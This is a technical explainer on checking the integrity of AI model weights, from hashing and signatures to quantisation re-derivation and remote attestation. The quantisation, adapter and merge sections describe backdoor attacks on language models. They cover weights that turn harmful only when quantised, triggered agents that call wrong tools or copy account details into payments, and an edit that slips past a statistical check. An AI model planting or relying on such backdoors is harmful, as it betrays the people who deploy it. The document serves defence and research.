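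### The cost of hashing

The time it takes to hash a model is its size divided by the speed:

*t* = *size* / *speed*

NVIDIA's signed copy of Llama 3.1 is 131.43 GB. Checking the signature takes so little time that it doesn't affect the total.

| Speed | Time for 131.43 GB |
|---|---|
| About 0.32 GB/s, as Dhekne measured | 6 minutes 45 seconds |
| 2 GB/s | 66 seconds |
| 10 GB/s | 13 seconds |

Dhekne's tool took 3.3 seconds for a file of about 1 GB, and its speed hardly varied with file size. The top row assumes the same speed for a much larger model. To reach 10 GB/s, a server would normally need several processor cores hashing different files or parts of files at once, and a disk that can supply data that fast.

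The bank can avoid much of the delay by hashing files as they arrive. A network connection of 10 gigabits per second delivers 1.25 GB/s, so the download takes 105 seconds. A program that hashes at 2 GB/s will finish almost as soon as the download does. This shortens the check after download but not the one at load.

An extra minute hardly matters for an agent that starts once a day. A service that starts 200 copies of the model a day would spend 3 hours 40 minutes of server time on hashing at 2 GB/s, and each new copy would be ready a minute later while customers waited. It makes sense for such a service to use dm-verity or a faster hashing method.

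### Hashing on graphics processors

Large models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which can do thousands of calculations at once. Two designs from October 2025 also use GPUs for hashing.

*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) copies the weights into the GPU's memory and hashes them there. An ordinary hash function works through a file from start to finish, so it can't make much use of a GPU. Sentry divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes the blocks at the same time and combines the digests in a Merkle tree. Because the check comes after the copying, it detects changes made on disk or on the way to the GPU.

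The paper reports that Sentry hashes models up to 269 times as fast as an ordinary processor when using SHA-3, a newer hash function. The speedup was smaller for SHA-256 because modern processors have special instructions for it. Sentry was up to 30 times as fast on the main test machine and 52 times as fast on an A100, a data-centre GPU. The fastest version needed only 54 MB of extra memory for the largest model tested.

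That model, GPT2-XL, has 1.6 billion parameters and took up 8.6 GB. A 131 GB model would have to be spread over several of the 48 GB cards that Gan and Ghodsi used, and they did not test that setup. Sentry also works only on NVIDIA GPUs. It is designed to move data straight from disk to GPU, but in the tests the data still passed through main memory.

The bank could not simply replace its OMS check with Sentry. The root of Sentry's tree differs from the file's digest, so Fernhill would have to sign that root as well. Sentry's model check covers only the weights, so another program would have to verify the chat template, tokenizer and configuration. Since Sentry checks a model after loading it, a malicious pickle file could run its code before the check began.

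Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, propose a similar system for Intel's GPUs, with code meant to be portable to other makes. It handles a model too big for the GPU's memory by hashing one portion at a time. They plan to eventually run both the check and the model inside hardware that can prove what software it is running.

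Spoczynski and Melara say that their system cuts the check on a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds. Seconds are plausible, but "minutes" may overstate how long ordinary processors take. The paper estimates that they would need 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 models of 50 GB each, which is 1.4 to 2.8 GB/s. At that speed, a 100 GB model takes 36 to 72 seconds. The paper also claims that the system needs less than a millisecond per gigabyte. This could be true only of data already in the GPU's memory, because the connection the paper describes carries 32 GB/s and so takes about 31 milliseconds to deliver each gigabyte. For the 131 GB model, the transfer alone would take about 4 seconds.

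The design is meant to ensure that the model an agent loads is the one that was checked, but the paper's sample code doesn't ensure this. The loader reads the file and hashes it on the GPU, then opens it again to load the model, so the file could change in between. The code also marks the model as verified before comparing its digest with anything, and it checks signatures only if the caller supplies the signers' keys. These problems need to be fixed before the code is reused.

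The more recent *SILK* (2026) verifies a model's weights during use, whenever the chip reads them from memory. In a test on a model with half a billion parameters, this added 0.41% to the running time. These checks deal with tampering after the model has loaded, so they would complement the check at load.

### Common mistakes

Accepting any valid signer is the most serious mistake. The keyless commands from OpenSSF and IBM require an identity and a login provider, so they are hard to forget. But a developer who wants one script for every model might read the signer's name from the signature file and pass it to the tool as the expected identity. Every properly signed model would then pass, including one signed by an attacker. The expected identity has to come from the bank's own settings.

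Exceptions for certain files can also weaken the check. The README for Sigstore's Kubernetes add-on, *Model Validation Controller*, describes options to skip certain paths or to accept any file that is missing from the manifest. The second option would let an attacker add an adapter that the loading program picks up automatically. Annotations on a single pod can also override the settings for the whole group, so whoever deploys the pod can weaken the security team's policy. The bank's agent could do this too, because it can deploy to the cloud account. The bank should refuse pods with such annotations, and keep logs and temporary files outside the model's directory so that nobody needs the exceptions.

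The third mistake is to check the signature only once. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) calls this "checked once, trusted forever" and finds it in several kinds of agent software, including skill packages whose signatures are checked at installation but not when the agent later uses them. Models have a less obvious version of the problem. Kliukovkin points out that when a model server crashes and restarts inside its pod, Kubernetes does not run the init container again, so the server reloads the files without a check. The bank has to replace the whole pod to force a new check.

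Sigstore's add-on can also repeat its check at set intervals, such as every ten minutes. If a later check fails, the add-on logs the error and marks the pod as not ready, without shutting it down. Kubernetes normally stops sending requests to that pod, but an agent inside it that collects its own work from a mailbox could keep working. The bank needs an alert on that log message and a rule that stops the agent.

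## Quantised, fine-tuned and merged models

Fernhill signs its model at full precision, which usually means 16 bits per weight, but many people run a quantised copy made by a stranger. At 4 to 5 bits per weight, a 140-gigabyte model shrinks to about 40 gigabytes and fits on a well-equipped desktop computer.

### Block quantisation

Most copies meant for ordinary computers are GGUF files, and people usually make them with llama.cpp, an open-source program for quantising and running models. It divides the weights into small blocks. For each block it chooses a scale, then replaces every weight with a whole number, its code, so that

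weight ≈ scale × code

Quantising the weights 0.31, −0.12, 0.07 and 0.22 with a scale of 0.05 gives the codes 6, −2, 1 and 4. When the model runs, these codes become 0.30, −0.10, 0.05 and 0.20. Some GGUF types also store an offset for each block.

The llama.cpp program tries several scales and keeps the one with the smallest total error. Publishers often also give it a calibration file, which records how much each weight mattered when the model processed sample text, so that it can preserve the important weights more accurately.

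### The quantiser's own signature

Suppose Pebble, another invented publisher, uploads a 4-bit copy of *fernhill-1* and signs it. The bank can confirm that the copy came from Pebble and hasn't changed since it was signed. But if Pebble planted a backdoor while quantising, the signature would still be valid. Fernhill's signature doesn't help, because it covers only the original model and nothing connects the two files.

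Liu and Tsai argue that the only way to connect a quantised model to the signed weights is what they call re-derivation, which means repeating the quantisation from those weights and comparing digests. Software projects already do this with programs. The Linux distribution Debian can rebuild more than 96% of its packages and get identical bytes.

If the bank has the disk space, an easier option is to download Fernhill's signed weights, verify them, quantise them itself and sign the result. Fernhill could also publish and sign its own quantised copies. Re-derivation is for users who rely on copies quantised by an unknown third party.

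### What 198 publishers' pages disclosed

In August 2026, Liu and Tsai selected the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and excluded two that contained no GGUF weights. The remaining 198 came from 61 publishers. Liu and Tsai picked one file from each repository, usually the 4-bit version, and checked whether the publisher had disclosed everything needed to reproduce it: the full-precision weights, the version of the quantising program, any calibration file, and the environment in which the program was built, such as the compiler and processor type.

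None of the 198 passed. The test measured disclosure, and failing it does not mean that a file cannot be reproduced. Liu and Tsai later reproduced several of them. GGUF has no field for the build environment, so no file could have passed on its metadata alone, and so Liu and Tsai also searched the model cards. Nineteen named the llama.cpp release and one gave some of the build settings, but none named the compiler or the processor. The weights and any calibration file were available for 148 of the repositories, or for 111 if the full-precision file had to be in the same repository.

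### Two missing settings

For the trial, Liu and Tsai chose four repositories of Qwen models from one publisher, bartowski, who discloses more than most. Each repository offered a 4-bit and an 8-bit copy. Using only the model cards, they reproduced one of the eight files. When they supplied two settings that the cards left out, they reproduced seven on x86 processors (made by Intel and AMD) and five on ARM processors (such as those in recent Apple computers).

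One missing setting was the recipe, which specifies the precision of each group of weights. A label such as "Q4_K_M" did not fully describe it, because the publisher had kept some groups at higher precision than the standard version of that type. Liu and Tsai tried to match all 23 published versions of one model, and matched none with the label alone but all 23 with the recipe. Anyone can read the recipe from the header of the published file, which makes this gap less serious.

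The other was a compiler setting called floating-point contraction, which controls whether the processor rounds once or twice when it calculates *a* × *b* + *c*. Suppose the processor keeps three significant figures and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. If it rounds the product first, it gets 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01. If it rounds only at the end, it gets 0.0088. A difference like this can make the search choose another scale, which changes the stored bytes.

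Liu and Tsai tested this by quantising the same model on an ARM and an x86 machine. Three of four GGUF types differed between the machines with the default settings, but all four matched with contraction switched off. Switching it off had no measurable effect on how well the model predicted text. A proposal to make this the default in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

The file that couldn't be reproduced was a 4-bit copy made with an older release of llama.cpp, which compiles differently depending on the machine's processor. The closest of six builds matched 170 of the file's 339 groups of weights. A later test did reproduce a copy of an IBM Granite model, but that copy also came from bartowski, so other publishers' files may be harder to reproduce.

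### The calibration file

All these attempts used the publisher's own calibration file. Liu and Tsai also tried to recreate that file from the same model and sample text, but none of its 186 sets of values matched exactly. The values typically differed by about 5 parts in 100,000, yet quantising with the recreated file changed 141 of the model's 335 groups of weights.

Pebble therefore has to publish the calibration file itself, not just a link to the sample text, and include the file's digest among the signed inputs. But the digest only identifies which calibration file Pebble used. Pebble could still have chosen one that preserves the wrong things, and re-derivation would reproduce the same result.

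### Why a near match is not enough

If a rebuilt copy differs slightly from Pebble's, the bank might hope to tell harmless rounding from tampering. Liu and Tsai tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Differences between compilers changed about 0.2% of the weights, typically by 1.4% of the standard deviation for the weight's group. Raising or lowering a code by one step typically moved a weight by 27% of that standard deviation, which is much easier to spot.

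Their statistical test caught every model in which they had altered at least 0.2% of the weights, chosen at random. Below that level, an attacker could hide about two million small edits among the differences the test had to tolerate.

A careful attacker needs far fewer. Liu and Tsai altered one row of the table that links the model's calculations to its vocabulary, keeping each edit too small for the test to count. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and the test did not detect the change. The same method failed on "two plus two equals". An agent's tool requests also use words from this table, so a similar edit might swap one tool's name for another, though the study didn't try this.

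In an Internet-Draft, a type of proposal that anyone can submit to the body that sets internet standards, Sharif describes a chain of signed claims from training data to deployment. For quantised models, the chain includes digests of the source, the copy and the quantising tool, along with an error tolerance for each layer. Liu and Tsai point out that a small targeted edit could stay within such a tolerance. The same problem applies to any standard that accepts approximate matches.

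### A signed list of inputs

Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantises a model should sign a manifest of everything that went into the copy. They write the process as

*Q* = *T*(*W*, *θ*, *C*, *M*; *E*)

where *Q* is the quantised copy and *T* is the quantising program. The manifest would record each input:

| Input | What Pebble would record |
|---|---|
| *W*, the full-precision weights | Their digest |
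| *θ*, the recipe | The type used for each group of weights |
| *C*, the calibration file | Its digest, with the file available to download |
| *M*, the tokenizer, chat template and metadata | Their contents or digests |
| *E*, the environment | The llama.cpp release, compiler, processor type and contraction setting |

Anyone could then repeat the process. Volunteers or companies would publish signed reports of a match or mismatch in a transparency log, and the bank could read them without quantising anything itself. One honest rebuilder is enough to expose a cheat, as long as all honest rebuilds produce the same bytes, which is why the compiler setting matters so much. A tool called ggufpacker already publishes similar reports for copies that people make with it, but a general network of rebuilders would need funding.

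The bank also has to check *W*. In most GGUF repositories, *W* is the publisher's own conversion of the model to a 16-bit GGUF file. Its digest won't match anything Fernhill signed, so somebody has to repeat the conversion too. Liu and Tsai did this for one repository and got an exact match.

### The cost of checking a sample

Re-deriving a whole model takes time, so the bank could check a sample instead. Pebble would arrange the copy's blocks in a Merkle tree and sign the root. The bank would then pick a few blocks at random, quantise the matching parts of the original and compare the results.

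Suppose the copy has *N* units, an attacker has altered *m* of them, and the bank checks *k* different ones. The chance of finding at least one altered unit is

*P* = 1 − C(*N* − *m*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With 10 altered units among 10,000, the chance of missing them all is about (1 − *k*/10,000)¹⁰. For a 95% chance of finding one, this has to fall to 0.05, which takes about 2,590 checks. The number depends heavily on how much the attacker changed:

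| Altered units among 10,000 | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 294 |
| 10 | About 2,590 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

Sampling detects clumsy tampering well but is poor at detecting the targeted edit, which changed only one row of a table. Real models also have far more units. Liu and Tsai calculate that a 7-billion-parameter model has about 27 million, and that finding one of 100 altered units would take up to 800,000 checks. The bank would also have to download all the original weights to confirm that the parts it compared were genuine, so it may as well re-derive the whole copy.

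### Weights that turn harmful when quantised

Re-derivation shows that a copy was correctly quantised from particular weights. It gives no protection if somebody built those weights to turn harmful when quantised, because an honest quantiser would then produce a harmful model and every rebuild would match it.

This is possible because rounding discards information. With a scale of 0.05, the weights 0.29 and 0.31 both get the code 6. So an attacker can start with a model that misbehaves and retrain the full-precision version to behave, keeping most weights close enough to their old values that the quantised copy hardly changes. Anyone who tests the full-precision model sees nothing wrong.

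Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, showed that this works on the GGUF types most people use. They altered Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters in three ways and measured each version before and after 4-bit quantisation:

| Measure | Original model | Altered, full precision | Altered, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code without detected security flaws | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Replies that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |
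| Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |

At full precision, the altered model wrote safer code than the original, which would have made it attractive to download. A single altered model could also target nine GGUF types at once, though this weakened the effect on its code. Liu and Tsai ran the published attack code on a model with half a billion parameters and didn't get a working attack, so the attack may be harder to reproduce than these figures suggest.

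In *AGENTQ*, Liu and Yan (2026) applied the idea to agents. They altered six models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters so that a trigger would make them call the wrong tool, insert extra text into a tool request or recommend a particular travel company. At full precision, the trigger never worked. After quantisation, it worked 76% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and task. In 15 of 18 comparisons, the models kept at least 86% of their normal performance.

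In one test, Liu and Yan ran the same files on two servers that differed only in a loading setting. The full-precision server behaved normally, while the 4-bit server misbehaved every time they used the trigger. The loading program quantised the weights in memory, so there was no separate quantised file to sign, and a signature check would have passed on both servers. In a simulated banking task, the 4-bit agent copied account details from earlier tool results into an outgoing payment in all 20 attempts for each secret.

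The method worked with formats that round each weight separately, but it failed with GPTQ, in which rounding one weight affects its neighbours. Liu and Yan tested no models larger than 9 billion parameters and did not test GGUF. The malicious GGUF files that investigators found in November 2026 used much simpler methods.

### Testing and repairing the quantised model

Comparing the weights with those of the original model didn't reveal Liu and Yan's attack. They recommend running the same tests at full precision and at every quantised setting, and investigating any difference in the results. The bank should run whole agent tasks this way, including in the exact format it will deploy, and compare the tool requests. Because tests can miss a trigger, the bank should also use only weights from producers it trusts.

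Adding a little random noise to the weights before quantising can break the attack, because it pushes some weights over a rounding boundary. Egashira and colleagues found that this worked, but the right amount of noise varied between models, and too much made the model worse. A bank that doesn't know whether an attack is present can't easily tell when it has added enough.

Seo, Park and Park (2026), in *ReQOR*, propose a repair that doesn't require knowing the attack. It feeds the same inputs to the full-precision and quantised versions of each part of the model, finds the main differences between their outputs, and corrects these with a small adapter. On a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, three attacks had made the quantised version comply with 82% to 88% of harmful requests. The repair brought this below 4%. Random noise, at the better of two levels, did about as well against these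 attacks. It largely failed against a newer attack, which the repair still weakened considerably.

Seo and colleagues tested models of up to 3 billion parameters, and none of their tests involved agents. Their repair has an advantage for signing because it leaves the quantised weights unchanged. The bank can still compare those weights with a re-derived copy and sign the adapter as part of its own deployment. Repairs that change the rounding would make that comparison fail.

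### Chained signatures

Fine-tuning changes the weights too, so a fine-tuned model needs its own signature. CoSAI recommends a new signature after every such step, and treats linking these signatures into a chain as a stage beyond basic signing. Each link is a provenance claim, a producer's signed statement that it made one model from another by a particular process.

Suppose Corvid, an invented software company, fine-tunes *fernhill-1* to fix banking software, and Pebble quantises the result. The chain uses each model's root digest, again invented and shortened:

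| Signer | Model it started from | Model it produced |
|---|---|---|
| Fernhill | None | b3c8…05ee |
| Corvid | b3c8…05ee | 77d1…e2a0 |
| Pebble | 77d1…e2a0 | 5f0a…91bc |

The bank starts with the file it is about to run and works backwards. It computes the file's root digest, finds Pebble's claim about that digest, and reads which model Pebble started from. It does the same with Corvid's claim and ends at Fernhill's signature. At each step it checks the signature and decides whether it trusts the signer for that kind of work. It might trust Pebble to quantise models but not to train them.

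With a complete chain, the bank knows who takes responsibility for each step. If Fernhill announces a flaw in *fernhill-1*, the bank can see at once that its agent may be affected. If the agent misbehaves, investigators know whom to ask. Spoczynski and Melara warn that a single signature makes it hard to work out whose contribution caused a problem.

But the chain doesn't show that Corvid's training was harmless, or even that its claim is true. Corvid could have started from a different model and copied Fernhill's digest into the claim. The bank can check Pebble's step by repeating it. Repeating Corvid's training would rarely give the same weights, because training involves random choices and depends on the hardware, so the bank has to trust Corvid's claim about that step.

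Researchers are looking for ways to test such claims by examining the models themselves. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* proposes comparing how a model's weights and knowledge changed during fine-tuning. This might expose a false claim of descent, but a model that really did come from Fernhill's could still have a backdoor that Corvid added.

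There is no settled way to record a chain yet. In 2025, OpenSSF announced plans to add details such as training data sources to OMS, and the second version of the format is meant to keep such claims together. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* instead uses a signed manifest that lists the source files as "ingredients".

### One unsigned link

Now suppose Corvid signed nothing. Pebble's claim still contains the digest of Corvid's model, so the bank knows exactly which files Pebble quantised. It doesn't know who made them, how they were made, or whether they came from *fernhill-1*. Fernhill's signature is still valid, but the bank can't use it to verify anything about the model it is about to run. A hub that labelled this model "based on *fernhill-1*, signature verified" would mislead its users.

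CoSAI expects such gaps to be common and says companies need fallbacks that preserve whatever they can still verify. The bank's safest rule is to treat everything before the gap as unknown. Corvid could sign its model now, which would identify the files and make Corvid answerable for them but wouldn't rule out earlier tampering. The bank could also repeat the fine-tuning from Fernhill's signed weights if it has the training data. Otherwise, it should judge the model as it would an anonymous upload and not give it access to the cloud key.

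### Adapters

An adapter avoids some of this trouble because it leaves the original weights unchanged. The usual method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which stores the change to a large table of weights *W* as two much smaller tables, *B* and *A*:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million weights. A rank-16 adapter for that table holds 131,072, less than 1% as many.

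If Corvid distributes its work as an adapter, the bank can check Fernhill's signature on the base model and Corvid's on the adapter, then combine them as it loads the model. Corvid's claim should include the base model's digest so the bank can check that the adapter and base model belong together. If Corvid merges the adapter into the base model's weights before publishing, the files change and Fernhill's signature no longer matches. The bank should therefore ask for the adapter separately and do any combining itself.

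According to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of adapters, and users often deploy them after no more than a quick test. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack called LoRATK, in which an attacker trains one adapter with a backdoor and combines it with other people's useful ones. The combined adapters still do their jobs and the backdoor still works, so the attacker can spread one backdoor through many adapters without any further training.

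A trusted base model also helps with repairing a backdoored adapter. In *LoRA-Patch*, Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that planting a backdoor changes the direction of an adapter's weights relative to those of the base. Their method adjusts the adapter to correct this, takes less than 20 seconds and leaves the base untouched. It reduced the effect of five kinds of backdoor on three models. The correction only makes sense if the base is genuine, which the bank can establish from Fernhill's signature. The bank then needs to sign the repaired adapter, because Corvid's signature no longer matches it.

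### Merges

People also merge several fine-tuned models into one, hoping to combine their skills without further training. A simple method takes the difference between each model and their shared base, multiplies it by a chosen number, and adds the results to the base:

*θ*(merged) = *θ*(base) + *λ*₁(*θ*₁ − *θ*(base)) + *λ*₂(*θ*₂ − *θ*(base))

A signed claim about a merge has to name the base, every parent, the method and the numbers *λ*. Some methods also drop part of each difference at random, so the claim would also need the random seed. Other people could then in principle repeat the merge and compare digests, as with quantisation, but Liu and Tsai didn't test merges.

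One backdoored parent can be enough to compromise a merged model. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (*Merge Hijacking*, 2025) built a model that passes its backdoor to whatever a user merges it with, while the merged model keeps its normal skills. A chain of signatures would at least show the bank which parent to suspect.

Models that behave acceptably on their own can become harmful when merged. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split a harmful change between two models so that it took full effect only when the two were merged. They tested three pairs of models on 520 harmful requests. Ordinary merges complied with 1.9% to 24.0% of the requests, while merges of the altered models complied with 71.9% to 85.4%.

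The parent models were more harmful than the paper's title suggests. One altered Llama 2 model complied with 26.3% of the requests, up from 3.1%, and one altered Llama 3 model complied with 23.3%, up from 1.0%. A tester who had the original models for comparison would have noticed these increases. The increase was much smaller in the Mistral pair, where the original models already complied with more than a fifth of the requests.

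The attacker also has to get the victim to merge two particular models, which is harder than getting them to download one. But both models could have valid signatures and signed claims reporting their safety scores. Those claims would be true of the parent models but would not show whether the merged model is safe. The bank should test any merge as a new model, sign it with its own key only if it passes, and test it again after quantising it.

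## Verifying a model that is already running

A file signature doesn't help a customer who never receives the files. If the bank's agent sends its prompts to a copy of *fernhill-1* on someone else's servers, the bank receives only text and has no model files to hash. A signature also can't protect weights already in memory. Changing them leaves the signed files on disk untouched, so later checks of those files will still pass.

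### How a host can serve a different model

Suppose the bank reaches *fernhill-1* through a router, a service that forwards each request to one of many companies that host the model. Any of those hosts, or the router itself, could answer with something else. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways for a host to save money: using a smaller model when the servers are busy, lowering the precision of the weights, skipping layers, cutting the prompt short, or reusing an old answer to a similar question. If a host does any of these only occasionally, the customer can't tell from the text.

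Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes an attacker who tampers with the stream of text on its way to the user. With an agent, the attacker might need to alter only a single tool request.

Intruders do get into hosts. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the router OpenRouter dropped three hosts in November after a test with planted secrets exposed months of prompt theft. An intruder who can steal prompts may also be able to change replies.

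The clearest figures on outright substitution come from unofficial resellers of well-known models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) sent test questions to 24 endpoints, the addresses where these services accept requests, and compared the answers with a database of known models. Eleven endpoints failed this comparison, and three more gave answers noticeably far from the official model's. At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 answered like GLM-4 or DeepSeek-V3, which are cheaper open models. These resellers were already a dubious group, so the figures don't show how often established hosts cheat.

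### Testing the replies

Tests like this one can miss a quantised copy of the right model, according to earlier work reviewed in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025). Hosts can also evade them by switching to another model at random or by recognising the test questions.

A newer test looks for hosts that substitute only some of the replies. TokenRhythm Technologies (2026), in *API-TAIL*, runs the claimed model on the same prompt and measures how surprising the host's reply is to it:

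*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σ*σ*ₜ²)

Here *s*ₜ is the surprise of the reply's token number *t* (a token is a word or part of a word), *H*ₜ is the expected surprise at that point under the claimed model, and *σ*ₜ² is the variance of that surprise. A reply from the claimed model should score near zero. Honest hosts use different randomness settings, which shifts all the scores together, so the test first finds the setting that centres the whole batch. It then counts the replies that still score above 3 and flags the host if there are more of them than honest set-ups produce.

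The results depend heavily on the substitute. These are the chances of catching a host that replaces 10% of the replies from Qwen3.8-27B, using 200 ordinary requests:

| Substitute | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's own platform | 0% |

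The last two rows show the same model served from two places, so how a company runs a substitute model can matter as much as which one it picks. Doubling the number of requests did not improve the result in the last row.

The test flagged each of 26 apparently honest endpoints in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. If the bank audited the most frequently flagged of these every week, it would expect three or four false alarms a year, so it should repeat the test before accusing anyone. An audit costs less than 16 cents in requests and takes up to eight minutes on a GPU. But the tester needs the claimed model's weights, so this method doesn't work for closed models.

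Batch tests are also unlikely to catch a careful attacker. If a host replaces one reply in 10,000, a batch of 200 has only a 2% chance of containing a replacement. If the attacker waits for the bank's agent to prepare a deployment, the sample would probably never include a replaced reply.

Quantisation is harder to detect than a change of model. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), audits of randomly chosen requests caught more than 40% of those answered by a substitute model, but as few as 1.3% of those answered by a quantised copy. At those rates, a 95% chance of catching a host takes 6 audited requests if it always substitutes the model, but could take 229 if it always quantises. The false-alarm rate is estimated to be below 1 in 100,000, but the experiments covered only thousands of requests, too few to confirm this. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also found that detecting a 4-bit copy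 depends on the model and the questions.

Odd behaviour doesn't prove substitution either. *So you want to use OpenRouter?* (Moustafa, 2026) reproduces OpenRouter's scores for about 30 hosts of one DeepSeek model. On the airline tasks in τ-Bench, a tool-use benchmark, DeepSeek's own service scored 81% and the lowest host scored 58%, supposedly with the same weights. Hosts choose their own numerical precision and write their own code for reading tool requests, and either choice can introduce faults. A 23-point drop matters for an agent whatever the cause, so the bank should tell the router which host to use and test that host on the bank's own tasks.

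Verification is much easier when the host cooperates. With *TOPLOC*, the host sends a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. Someone with the weights repeats the calculations and compares the results. In the published tests, this caught every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms. The method suits an open model on a rented server, where the bank can get Fernhill's signed weights and check a sample of replies. Song points out that a customer of a closed model has neither the weights nor the full prompt.

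### Hardware attestation, step by step

Some processors can sign evidence about which software they are running. This hardware attestation lets someone check a remote server before trusting it with a secret. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, published on 23 September 2026, describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a proposal for producers that want customers to run their confidential weights without being able to copy them.

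Suppose Fernhill sends the bank an encrypted model under this scheme:

1. Fernhill approves the serving software and records its measurement, a digest of the state the software should be in. The custody manifest identifies the weights and lists the approved measurements. Fernhill signs it, and so does the custodian, who runs the service that releases keys.
2. The bank starts the software in a trusted execution environment, which uses the hardware to isolate a program from other software on the machine. The processor measures what it has started.
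3. The server asks the key service for the decryption key. The service replies with a challenge, a fresh value that it will accept only once.
4. The server makes a temporary key pair. The processor signs evidence that covers the measurement, the challenge and the temporary public key.
5. The key service checks the processor's signature against keys it already trusts, and compares the challenge and measurement with the values it expects. If the manifest demands evidence from the GPU as well, the service checks that too. It also checks whether anyone has revoked the approval.
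6. If everything matches, the service encrypts the model's key so that only the temporary private key can unlock it. The server can now decrypt the weights and take requests from the agent.

The challenge stops an intruder from replaying old evidence. The temporary key stops an intruder from using another server's valid evidence to obtain the model key, because the intruder couldn't decrypt the model key. The key service must also hold its own pinned copy of the custody manifest. If it accepted any manifest the server sent, an attacker could write one that approved the attacker's software and sign it properly.

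The published run showed that the comparison in step 5 works in software, but it did not test any of this on real hardware. It used synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, loaded no weights and started no trusted execution environment. The program released the placeholder key for an approved measurement and withheld it for a different one. The project's code also passed 91 of its own test cases, but these used made-up certificate roots for the processor evidence and did not cover the cryptographic check of GPU evidence.

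Even a complete version would have limits. A measurement identifies the software but does not show that it is safe. If Fernhill approves a server program that can export the weights, the attested program can export them too. The proposal also requires the server to renew its permission at intervals, and to stop serving and wipe the key if renewal fails. Whether the key is gone from memory depends on how the operator implements the wiping.

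### Connecting the signed weights to the attested server

For a hosted model, the bank can do the checking itself. It sends the challenge to the host, examines the evidence, and holds back its prompts until the measurement matches one it has approved. The connection has to end inside the attested environment. Otherwise the host could show the bank evidence from an approved server and send the bank's prompts to another.

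The bank also has to check what the measurement covers. A measurement of the serving program may leave out the weights, which are usually on a separate disk, so a host could run the approved program with a different model. To prevent this, the host can include the weights in the measured image. It can also run a program that accepts only weights with a particular digest, so that approving the program also approves the weights. A third option is to store the weights on a dm-verity disk, which Linux checks block by block, and include the disk's root digest in the settings that the processor measures.

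Tinfoil, which sells access to models on attested hardware, uses dm-verity for its weights. The dm-verity root digest is not in Fernhill's manifest, so a customer of such a service still needs evidence that the disk was built from the files Fernhill signed. If the weights are public, the customer could rebuild the disk from those files and compare root digests. For a closed model, Fernhill would have to sign the root digest. The Weight Custody Manifest has an optional link to OMS that serves the same purpose by tying the signed model to the weights named in the custody manifest.

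A bank choosing a host can therefore ask for the attested measurement, the rule that ties that measurement to a model digest, and the producer's signature on the digest. A host that supplies only the measurement has shown which program it runs but nothing about the model.

Attestation also shifts trust to the chipmaker. Song objects that customers must now rely on the chipmaker's keys and firmware and on the chip's resistance to leaks, and that the method ties hosts to particular GPUs. It doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, for example. These limits are acceptable for a bank that already trusts its processors' makers, and attestation needs far less computation than the cryptographic proofs discussed below.

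### Signing each reply

A host could also sign every reply. The Internet-Draft *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) sets out a format for this. The signed data contains digests of the reply, the prompt and the deployed weights, along with the time, a sequence number and a value the host uses only once.

The draft has three levels of key. A long-lived root key signs the keys for each model family. A model key signs a statement that ties a short-lived key to one deployment, and that short-lived key signs the replies. The bank fetches the host's current public keys, checks the signature, and rejects a reply that is more than about five minutes old or repeats a value the bank has seen before.

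This would protect the bank against the router. If the router changed "deploy to the test server" to "deploy to production" in a tool request, the digest would no longer match. The bank should fetch the keys directly from the host, since a dishonest router could supply its own keys.

A signed reply would not protect the bank against the host. A host that runs a cheap model can write the digest of an expensive one into the signed data, and the signature will still be valid. Song calls such a receipt "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". The draft's statement about each deployment has a field for hardware evidence, which would help if the bank checked it and if the measured software had created the signing key. Unless both conditions hold, a signed reply is mainly useful in a dispute, because the host can't easily deny having sent it.

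Many hosts send replies piece by piece, and the draft puts the signature at the end, so an agent that acts on a tool request as soon as it appears will act before it can check the signature. The agent should wait for the signature or require the draft's optional signatures on each piece. The draft also makes it optional to compare the digest of the weights with a known value, but a bank that skips this comparison can't verify which model produced the reply, only which host sent it.

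The draft has little standing because it is one person's submission, and this version expired on 2 October 2026. Its "Standards Track" label means its author wants it to become a standard, but it is not one. It also relies on the P-256 curve, which has been a poor choice for new keys since the NSA's December advisory. Sharif wrote in March that no production system signed replies in a way that tied them to a model version and its training data.

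### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A host can prove mathematically that it performed inference (running a model to get a reply) correctly. The host first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes one exact set of weights. For each reply, it then produces a proof that the committed weights and the given prompt lead to that text. The customer doesn't have to trust the host or a chipmaker, and if the proof is zero-knowledge, anyone can check it without learning the weights.

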